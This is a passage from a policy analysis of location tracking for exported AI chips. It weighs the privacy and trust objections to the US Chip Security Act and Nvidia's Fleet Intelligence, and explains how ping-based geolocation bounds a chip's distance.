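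Other critics agreed for different reasons. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also cites the Stored Communications Act, and warns that large stores of personal data attract hackers and government orders, which harms civil society groups around the world. The Consumer Choice Center objected that the rule would cover domestic users too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and ineffective, and wanted the president to revise or rescind the order behind them. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, joined several other associations in asking the Commerce Department to reconsider.

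Commerce seems never to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed and not enacted. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training reports, but the identity checks were based on a different order, from January 2021.

The November 2026 rule uses export law to collect some of the same facts. A data center gives its answers to a private supplier first, so a statute that restricts disclosure to the government may not block that step.

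### Companies and people

The critics of the 2024 proposal were largely defending individuals' privacy. Anyone with a credit card can rent a server, and a record of that person's name, payments and log-in times is personal data. Most chip-tracking records, however, concern companies. A ping identifies a device, and the November rule covers the location of a customer's headquarters and the identity of its ultimate parent. An individual, such as a journalist, is unlikely to rent enough processors to reach the rule's threshold.

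These records would still include some personal information. A check on who controls a customer may identify an individual shareholder, particularly at a young company wholly owned by its founder. On-site inspections would also record the names of staff. A custodian could protect these limited categories of information without giving up the rest of the record.

The threshold doesn't protect small customers from disclosure, though. A data center screens all its customers, so a supplier that asks for the complete screening file also gets the small customers' records. One of those customers might be an exiled newspaper or a human rights group. Its name is corporate data, but disclosing it could endanger the group's staff.

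The privacy objection was therefore strong against the 2024 proposal but is weak against a location check. How strong it is against the November rule depends mostly on whether suppliers ask for names.

### How a narrow mandate can widen

Some critics accept that a location check reveals little but fear what may come after it. Advocates of oversight have given them some grounds for this fear. Egan and Heim suggest that customer checks could become the groundwork for domestic AI safety regulation, and that governments might later oversee the computing used to run models as well as to train them. They see this as a benefit of the scheme, but people worried about surveillance would see it as a reason for concern.

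The Chip Security Act also allows for further measures. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the original bill as a two-stage plan. Location verification would come within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then study additional mechanisms, which the government could require within two years if it found them appropriate. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Senate text directed the departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips.

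The Center overstates the case when it concludes that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch. An order to study a kill switch does not require anyone to build one, and under the later House texts, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require one. But the Center is right that influential people want such controls. It cites a January 2024 report by the research organization RAND that proposed "offline licensing", in which each license lets a chip perform a limited amount of processing before the user must renew it.

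Representative Foster, the cosponsor who said Nvidia had privately called tracking feasible, told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a stricter bill next year, Infobae reports. It would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. An operating license lets an authority decide whether a chip may work at all, while a location check only shows where it is, so a foreign hospital or defense ministry would have good reason to care which one the law requires.

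Foster's plan shows that at least one supporter of the bill wants to go well beyond it, but Congress may not follow. The Chip Security Act gives nobody the power to switch off a diverted chip, so Foster would need a new majority for a new law. Those who oppose the bill as a first step have to show that it would make the second step easier. Technically it probably would, since a licensing system could reuse the servers and reporting channels set up under a location mandate. The political hurdle would remain, although Foster says that a recent scandal has increased his colleagues' support for strict location checks. The scandal concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies diverting chips.

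In March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, attacked the bill in DQIndia. He complained that the latest text raised the possibility of "workload verification," or checks on what chips were computing, and argued that even a hint of reporting on workloads would alarm friendly governments and companies. By June the House text no longer included the phrase, which narrowed the mandate. The 2024 cloud rule stalled, and Commerce withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of export limits on chips and models.

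The clearest case of widening so far is Nvidia's. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the company's location feature as an optional software update. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to be official partners to use the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, as Bloomberg first reported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that participation was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia had not said whether it would extend the requirement elsewhere.

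Within the month, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI processors, must use the tool. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. In about a year, an optional management tool had become a compulsory means of export enforcement, and Congress had not yet passed anything. Political pressure can evidently widen tracking without a new statute, so a limit written into the Chip Security Act would not bind a chipmaker that chose to go further.

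### "Tracking-free" chips

In a letter to the leaders of both houses of Congress on 8 September 2025, ITI, an association with 80 member companies, argued that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers market their products as "tracking-free" (ITI, 2025). ITI wrote that American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and what they "may perceive" as the more secure and private Chinese option. It wanted Congress to support a study of location verification instead, as the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had proposed.

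The argument depends on what buyers believe, so it could be right even if tracking were harmless. In DQIndia, Flynn calls allies' existing concerns about American technology "unfounded" but says they are growing. He cites countries that want to replace American software with open-source programs, and others that have banned certain American software from government use. These examples show that some governments already distrust American suppliers for other reasons, but not how much distrust a location check would add, or whether a government worried about the United States would feel safer with a Chinese chip.

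CSIS also expects some buyers to look elsewhere, and names France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel as countries whose companies might gain by appearing neutral. It compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying, partly because they feared American control through its software. The F-35 case shows that close allies take such control seriously, but those governments also worried about rising costs, and they were considering a weapon they might need in a war. Countries that want AI chips today will also find it hard to buy comparable ones from the four countries CSIS names.

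#### The H20 summons

China objected to tracking before any American law required it. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track a user's location or be shut down remotely. The summons came weeks after the Trump administration reversed its restriction on H20 sales to China.

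Nvidia replied within days: "There are no back doors in NVIDIA chips. No kill switches. No spyware," as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The company argued that a secret way into a chip is a vulnerability no matter who builds it, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature on smartphones, arguing that optional software under the user's control is not a hardware backdoor.

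By that standard, the November 2026 requirement falls somewhere in between. Fleet Intelligence is still software that the customer installs, and nobody has reported that it can disable a chip, but it is no longer optional for a neocloud outside the United States. Nvidia's 2025 denial covered backdoors and kill switches, so the company has not contradicted itself. Still, a customer could reasonably be suspicious of how quickly the software stopped being voluntary.

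The summons is weaker evidence about other buyers than industry groups suggest. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and an accusation about backdoors serves that purpose whether or not the regulator believes it. The summons does show that talk in Washington can damage a product that contains no tracking mechanism. Supporters of the bill might conclude that a public, limited specification would be easier to defend abroad than rumors.

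#### Tracking as a security risk

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives foreign buyers a more concrete reason for caution. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American agencies, allied governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A hostile state that found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those chips are and, in the worst case, use the mechanism to disrupt them. Older chips could keep the flaw for years after the rules changed. The Center also expects tracking to use some power and processing time, which would add up across a large data center.

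How serious this is depends on the design. According to CSIS, the bill's supporters argue that periodic location checks need not collect user data or slow a chip down, and that companies could add them through drivers or other software updates. Security specialists cited by TRT World agree that location verification need not compromise a chip or its customers' confidentiality. An attacker who broke into a mechanism that only signs timed messages would learn something about location, but could do far more damage through a mechanism that can stop the chip from running. The Center's worst cases mostly assume the second kind of mechanism.

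### The Clipper Chip comparison

CSIS and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both compare chip tracking with the Clipper Chip, and Nvidia cited the chip in its 2025 reply as an argument against kill switches and built-in backdoors. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data. Each encrypted call carried a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two government agencies held keys that investigators could use with this block to recover the call's encryption key and listen in. The government assured the public that the system was secure.

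In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its strong encryption while shutting the government out. The chip verified the government's access field with only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false fields until one passed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy incorrectly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor. Only one commercial phone included the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

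Clipper resembles a tracking mandate in a few respects. In both cases, people are expected to buy a product with a function that serves the government and does nothing for them. Blaze's discovery is a good precedent for the bill's technical problem, because a smuggler would want to forge a location check much as Blaze forged the access field. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies also began to market alternatives to Clipper on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and ITI fears that Chinese chipmakers will do the same.

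The comparison with Clipper overstates what the government could learn from a location check. Clipper exposed the content of private conversations to anyone who held the keys, whereas a location check exposes only a machine's rough location and gives nobody a key to the customer's data or models. Foster's operating licenses would be closer to Clipper, because their issuer would have lasting power over equipment that someone else had bought.

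The government also never forced private companies to adopt Clipper, and buyers in the 1990s who disliked it could use other encryption, some of it free software. A buyer of AI chips in 2026 has far fewer substitutes. So although Clipper's failure is good evidence of how customers respond to a distrusted product they can easily replace, it is poor evidence of how AI chip buyers will respond to tracking.

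### Whether tracking has cost any sales

No buyer is publicly known to have refused an American AI chip, or switched to another maker, because of tracking. ITI wrote of "strong indications" that the bill would make American companies less competitive, but did not name a lost order or a customer who had threatened to leave. Some commenters gave a similar warning in 2021, when Commerce first consulted on its cloud rule, predicting that foreign customers would move to providers based outside the United States.

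Nvidia's announcement of 30 November 2026 comes closest to a real test, and in the first days there were no reports of a neocloud refusing the software or cancelling an order. It is much too early to conclude anything from that, since customers have had little to refuse so far. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor the exact method of checking locations, and that European cloud companies still have practical questions. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalty for failing to comply.

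Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 processors when Nvidia made the announcement. Some customers evidently accept the software, though they may value it for managing their equipment and may not have to share locations with anyone. Nvidia offers partners in Southeast Asia a public endorsement and preferred access to its chips if they enroll. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) describes partner status as much sought after. A company that could easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere would have less reason to enroll.

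Nvidia's sales in China have suffered, but it is unclear how much distrust contributed. Nvidia now sells only small numbers of the H200, an older but still powerful processor that Trump cleared for export to China, and Beijing has been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Suspicion of backdoors may have contributed to the delays, but Beijing's preference for domestic chips would explain them equally well. American export controls had also already cut Nvidia's sales there. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, and links the fall to those controls.

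Chinese companies' behavior suggests that they still want Nvidia's chips badly. Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that in November 2026 some were trying to reserve rented Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared new American limits. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) relays a Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices and other documents, which found Chinese projects worth over $3 billion tied to restricted Nvidia processors. That total includes plans as well as finished installations. This demand shows that many users consider Chinese chips a poor substitute, but it can't show how law-abiding customers will react to a location check, because these buyers want chips that nobody is tracking.

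Falling share prices are no better evidence of distrust. CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, three neoclouds, lost between 26 and 36 percent of their market value in one week of November. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off* links the pressure on them to the new licenses for chip shipments to Southeast Asia and the coming limits on renting to Chinese companies. A neocloud that loses a Chinese client under those limits does so because the government forbade the business, whereas ITI's claim is about customers who are still allowed to buy and choose not to.

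That claim therefore remains a forecast, and a rather weak one for the next year or so, because chips are scarce and few buyers can be choosy. It could become stronger. ITI cites Chinese plans to triple production capacity, and if Chinese chips of similar quality became plentiful in Malaysia or the Gulf, sellers could start to lose orders over a tracking requirement that buyers tolerate today.

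## The argument that tracking requires little data

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that buyers have little reason for distrust, because a location check collects almost nothing about them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, makes this case most fully in its paper *The Chip Security Act*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, and several of the bill's backers in Congress make similar arguments. In June 2026, six companies that sell tracking services also wrote to Congress in support. A mandate would bring these companies customers, so their assurances need checking against independent evidence.

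### A rough location and nothing else

A ping-based check needs only a chip's identity and the time its signed reply takes to arrive. The Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a median of about 60 miles and considers that enough to identify the correct country nearly every time. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,900 square miles, more than 25 times the area of Singapore, so the check can't identify the building a chip is in. It can still show that a chip has been smuggled from Malaysia to China, because Kuala Lumpur is more than a thousand miles from the Chinese coast.

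The check also runs apart from the customer's work. The Action Fund compares it to temperature monitoring, which goes on during a training run without touching the data. Software that only answers pings could not read a model or slow a chip down, and a chip that had moved to another country would carry on computing as before. (The Action Fund overstates the kill-switch clause when it adds that the Act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms.)

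On this account, companies would receive and keep the location data themselves. They would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and no agency would get a live feed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* also says that companies, not the government, would prove that their chips are where they should be.

In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, explained why such coarse information would be useful. He said BIS had "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would separate chips that were very likely still in place from those that deserved a closer look. A law-abiding operator should welcome the checks, because they would give BIS less reason to visit it.

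Repeated pings also require less data than repeated inspections. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply, which sells location checks, repeats an allegation first reported by The Information. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, allegedly got thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell processors from data centers that were dismantled after passing an inspection, with the chips then shipped to China. To catch that, an inspector would have to keep returning, each time with access to serial numbers, rack maps and shipping logs. A daily ping would reveal the move while collecting much less. Operators who care about secrecy might therefore prefer the ping to the other mechanisms the bill allows, although operators with no internet connection could not use it.

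GeoComply also points to a precedent in financial sanctions. The Treasury Department's sanctions office expects online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to know where their users are, so that they don't serve people in sanctioned countries, and it recommends using geolocation data to do this. American authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars over such failures in the past five years. This is a fair precedent for making companies collect and keep locations, and if anything it is more intrusive than a chip check, because it locates people. But banks check customers' locations when they ask for a service, whereas a chipmaker would be checking on equipment it sold years ago.

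Supporters' last claim is that tracking would let more chips be sold. The Action Fund argues that without tracking, Washington must either block exports to whole regions because some buyers there are smugglers, or approve the exports and accept the smuggling. If chips were tracked, BIS could approve sales to buyers who can show that their chips stayed put. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise presents the Act as a condition for spreading American AI technology around the world. This is the most attractive part of the case for foreign buyers, since it offers them something in return for the data.

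### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The supporters' best evidence is that Nvidia already collects far more data than they are asking for. In December 2025, Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. A small software agent on each server streams measurements to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The agent can read the processors' settings but not change them. Nvidia said it would publish the agent's source code so that customers could check what it sends, and stressed that its processors contain no hardware tracking technology. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

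Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. The agent records each machine's name, network addresses, last start-up time and software versions, and the serial number of each processor. It repeatedly measures power use, temperature, memory use, errors and the traffic between processors. It also measures how busy each processor is, including the share of time that its tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI) are active and the number format they are using.

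None of this shows a customer's data or the contents of a model, but some of it shows what kind of work the chips are doing. Nvidia describes one measurement as important for tuning "quantized inference workloads", which means running finished models in a compressed form. It recommends the energy counter for finding which workloads or tenants (a cloud company's customers) use the most power. The Action Fund itself notes that power patterns could reveal a company's training schedule.

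#### How it estimates location

The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", which can stand for a data center, a state or a country. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of its user guide, the portal now takes the zone from the operator's own agent. The operator types in the zone when enrolling a machine and can leave it blank, according to *Usage*, Nvidia's manual for the agent. This is fine for an operator organizing its own equipment, but the label itself would not stop a smuggler from typing "Malaysia" for a server in Shenzhen.

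The agent also reports the machine's public internet address, which usually reveals the country it is in. An operator can hide the country by routing the connection through another one.

Timing is harder to fake. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports, citing Reuters, that the software estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an internet address lookup. When Reuters published its report in December 2025, Nvidia had shown the feature only in confidence and had not formally confirmed it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia later confirmed that the tool could show which country chips were in. Nvidia's published list of collected data doesn't mention the delay, though its servers could measure it without the agent.

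Fleet Intelligence can also use attestation once a day to check that a processor is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The tool offers this only for the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation includes the H100, one of the best-known controlled chips, so the tool has no such proof of identity for H100s.

#### Who sees the data

Customers can log in to see their own machines and download an inventory as a spreadsheet. Nvidia's cloud service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from all the machines in the system and plans to use it to predict failures.

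Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. This is hard to reconcile with the agent sending each machine's public IP address to Nvidia's servers, unless Nvidia has decided not to use the address to determine location. A customer that wants to keep all data on site can run the agent offline and save the results to a file.

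### From customer service to government audit

During Fleet Intelligence's first year, Nvidia's critics could reply that a smuggler would not install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made this point within days of the launch. The reply became somewhat weaker in November 2026, when Nvidia began requiring some overseas cloud companies to use the tool.

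The announcement of 30 November also changed what the data are for. Nvidia's press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, describes a tool that customers use to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." By that wording, the customer verifies the products and presumably hands over the result. TechRadar says Nvidia verifies them. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, says the neoclouds provide additional location information for the audits. The difference matters to a cloud company because, if it downloads its own inventory, it can remove everything except serial numbers and countries before an auditor sees the file. It can't do that if BIS gets the data from Nvidia.

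CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The company evidently doesn't consider the software a full substitute for inspections, so the hope that a light digital check would replace heavier ones has not yet been met for these customers.

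Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, which is a respectable trial, but the Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024 alone. The processors it covers also mostly belong to customers who enrolled willingly.

### What Nvidia's example proves

Fleet Intelligence and a prototype built to locate an H100 with off-the-shelf software are both good evidence that country-level tracking is possible. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a few generalist software engineers built the prototype in weeks. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips in its data centers for security.

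Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him the bill's requirements were feasible, which the company has not confirmed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's view that this went further than anything Nvidia had said in public. Foster cosponsored the bill and so has an interest in its requirements being seen as feasible, but he is a former physicist who has designed chips and is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical conversation.

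Foster's account is quite believable, because it is close to Nvidia's public position. The Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". A company can think that and still share the doubt the trade associations raised about whether the system would work on millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it. Foster said he didn't ask why Nvidia was not adopting such tools voluntarily, so his account doesn't show whether the company had privacy concerns.

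Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is much weaker evidence that tracking needs little data. A location check needs the device's identity and a reply time, while the tool sends dozens of measurements and keeps them for a year. The Action Fund uses this contrast to argue that anyone who accepts the tool should accept a location check, which is less intrusive. That argument works if a mandate produces a separate, narrow check. But if companies comply by installing Fleet Intelligence, as the neoclouds now must, the government's location check comes with power and utilization data, which counts against the supporters' argument.

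#### Voluntary and compelled data

The Action Fund's comparison also treats data given to a vendor as equivalent to data demanded for a government. An operator that installed Fleet Intelligence in early 2026 got warnings of failing processors in return for its data. It could study the source code first, and it could stop sending data at any time with a single command that also erased the agent's credentials. Presumably it had decided that the service was worth the disclosure. An operator that declined might have had more to hide from Nvidia, for instance because it was negotiating over prices.

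Customers' acceptance of the voluntary tool is poor evidence that they would accept compulsory tracking. Under a mandate, opting out would itself be suspicious, and a bad result would have worse consequences. Nvidia can stop selling to a customer, but the government can also fine or prosecute it. Some operators would therefore reasonably give their supplier a year of power readings and still object to giving BIS a single address.

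The Action Fund relies on the owner's control in another way, describing the ping software as "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner". That is reassuring for an honest owner, but the owner may also be the smuggler. A check can still work in that case if the owner can refuse to answer but can't forge an answer, and if somebody notices the refusal. Noticing it requires a list of the chips that should be answering and where each of them belongs. The ping may contain little data, but it is useful only alongside this inventory, which is more sensitive.

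### Whether the records would stay with companies

Supporters differ somewhat on what companies would have to report. The Action Fund says they would report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a wider duty to tell Commerce whenever an exported chip's location changes or differs from the one in the license application. A check accurate to 60 miles could not detect most of those changes, such as a move between two buildings in Johor. Both texts predate the June 2026 version, which makes the duty optional and ties it mainly to failed checks.

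The promise that companies would hold the data also conflicts with the supporters' view of those companies. To explain why industry opposes the bill, the Action Fund quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". If that is true, sellers could easily evade a law that lets them keep the results and relies on them to report any problems. The company would also have to do Fist's sorting of chips, unless BIS saw the results itself.

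The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, shows why officials might not accept a company's word. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang said the company had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the processors, Tom's Hardware reports. By then, American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year. The Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and made an on-site check with Singaporean officials the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The government can therefore seek privately held records when it has a suspect. This still protects privacy better than routinely transferring everybody's data, because companies that nobody suspects are left alone.

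The Action Fund's promise that the data will stay with companies depends mostly on whether Commerce can keep its own record of each chip's location and end user. If the final law retains that power and Commerce uses it, the promise will be broken, however little each ping collects. If Congress removes the power, the promise will be roughly true for law-abiding companies. Supporters could settle the matter by backing a bill without the power, but they would then rely on the honesty of sellers they accuse of profiting from smuggling.

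### Whether verified buyers would get more chips

BIS has shown some willingness to trade easier access for information. The November rule's license exemption for American-headquartered companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil requires monthly reports. However, a Malaysian-owned company can't qualify no matter how well it tracks its chips. The same rule abolished the Data Center Validated End User program, which was the closest thing to the bargain the supporters describe.

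Policymakers in Washington have also become more worried about who uses chips that stay in the approved country. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote a letter on 15 November 2026 citing reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia processors in overseas data centers. Location checks would always have shown those processors in the approved country. A foreign operator that wants more chips will probably also have to show who its customers are, and the supporters' assurances about location checks don't cover that information.

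## Proving a chip's location while disclosing only a region

An operator can reveal less when proving where its chips are than when proving who its customers are. A ping-based check doesn't require an address, and cryptographers have known for decades how to show that a genuine device replied without showing which one. But almost none of that cryptography runs on AI chips today. It also makes enforcement harder, because a verifier who can't tell chips apart will find it harder to notice that one is missing.

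### From a delay to a distance

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic procedure, which has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number over an encrypted connection and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
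4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a limit on the chip's distance.

Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives after t seconds can be no farther away than

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to travel out and back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 300,000 × 0.002 / 2 = 300 kilometers of the landmark. Light is about a third slower in glass, so the limit is about 200 kilometers if the signal went through ordinary fiber. A careful verifier would still use the larger figure, because it holds for any kind of connection.

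On either figure, the chip is not in China. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and no signal could make that round trip in less than about 13 milliseconds. But the 300-kilometer circle also includes the Malaysian state of Johor and some Indonesian islands. The city of Johor Bahru is about 25 kilometers from central Singapore. To rule out that city, a landmark in central Singapore would need to receive a reply in less than 0.17 milliseconds, and the chip may take longer than that just to sign the reply.

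Besides preventing replays, the new random number stops a chip from replying early to appear closer than it is, because the chip can't sign a number it hasn't received.

Signing time counts toward the delay. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, estimates it at probably less than a millisecond. One millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the distance estimate, which hardly matters in Singapore but could invalidate a check in Taiwan, whose main island is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese mainland at its closest. The post suggests first sending an ordinary unsigned ping to measure how slow the network is at that moment, so the verifier can tell how much of the delay comes from traffic.

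Each additional landmark adds a circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The nearest landmark usually narrows the area the most. If a second landmark in Penang, about 600 kilometers northwest of Singapore, measures 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometers of it. This cuts off the southeastern edge of the Singapore circle, which is mostly sea, but leaves both Singapore and Johor inside.

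Verifiers can narrow the area by estimating where the chip probably is. Some of the methods O'Gara and colleagues survey use past measurements to learn how delay relates to distance on a particular network, while others calculate the most likely position from all the landmarks' combined readings. One still works when an attacker controls some of the landmarks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even with that accuracy, a verifier often couldn't tell whether a chip was in Singapore or Johor.

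An estimate can also place a chip too far away because the signal took an indirect route, or too close because the formula overcorrected for such routes. A circle based on the speed of light can be larger than necessary, but the chip is inside it if the chip itself sent the reply and the landmark's clock is right. The circle is therefore better evidence that a chip isn't in China, while the estimate is more useful to an official deciding which data center to visit.

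### What the landmark learns

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that a location check would show nothing about the customer's work and "not even where exactly the chip is" (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). He is right about the timing of the chip's reply, but the landmark server also sees the reply's signature and the network address it came from.

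| Step | What it reveals | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the landmark | The data center's network address and the time | The landmark's operator; the internet provider can see that a connection took place |
| Signed reply | Which chip replied | The landmark's operator |
| Timing | A limit on distance from one landmark | The landmark's operator |
| Combining several landmarks | A region | Whoever combines the results |
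| Repeating the check | When the chip first came online, when it stopped answering, and how many chips share an address | Whoever keeps the logs |

The network address is probably the most revealing item. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 processors in October 2026 through monitoring pages that operators had left open to the internet. Lava tied the pages' roughly 2,000 network addresses to nearly 300 organizations. The pages also showed the processors' exact models and unique device identifiers, and nearly 60 percent of the processors were idle when Lava looked.

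A location check wouldn't collect utilization data, but the landmark's logs would pair device identifiers with addresses, as those pages did. The logs would cover every chip under the mandate, including those of careful operators. An address often identifies the operator, although, as Lava warned, it is not definitive evidence of where a chip is.

An operator would find it hard to hide its network address from the landmark. It could send its replies through an intermediary, but a distant one would add delay and so widen the circle in which the chip could be. A gateway in the same building would add very little delay, but it would hide only which server replied, not which company owns it. The practical protection is for the landmark to delete the address after the check.

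Repeated contact is easier to limit. Checks on a fixed schedule would reveal less about an operator's routine than checks that run whenever a server starts. The checks also don't need to be frequent, since dismantling a data center and shipping its chips abroad takes days.

Who runs the landmarks matters a great deal. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set them up, that each landmark can record its results, and that BIS periodically asks exporters or end users to start a check. Nvidia would then hold the logs for its customers, some of whom are also its competitors.

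### Reporting only a yes or no

The simplest remedy is for the landmark server to do the calculation, report to BIS or a supplier only whether the chip is in a permitted region, and discard the rest. This would work with existing chips because it changes only what the server passes on.

Proving that a chip is in a region discloses less when the region is larger. Confirming that a chip is in Malaysia reveals much more about its location than confirming that it is outside the countries of concern, an area that covers most of the world. The broader claim is also easier to prove. The Singapore landmark could confirm it for any chip that replied in less than 13 milliseconds, without locating the chip. That would probably be enough under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, which requires determining only whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern.

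The landmark still receives all the information under this arrangement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method that would avoid this by having the chip make the measurement. The paper proposes adding a tamper-resistant secure processor, called a FlexHEG, to AI hardware. The device would contact the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and time the reply. It could then issue a signed statement that it is in an allowable area, without giving even a rough position.

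This design shifts the burden of trust from the chip's owner to the verifier, who now relies on the chip's own clock and software. Both are in the hands of an owner who may be a smuggler, so the design, which has not been built, needs much better physical protection than current chips have.

The most private location check may concern anyone who worries about mandates widening, because it would come with hardware that allows far more control than a ping. A processor trusted to verify its own location could also enforce limits on what the chip computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding location checks to a finished FlexHEG would be easy and could take less than a year. But it points out that a strong FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because authorities could govern the chip remotely wherever it was.

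### Replying without identifying the chip

Another approach still has the landmark do the timing but hides the chip's identity from it. An ordinary signature would reveal that identity, because the landmark needs the chip's own public key to check the signature.

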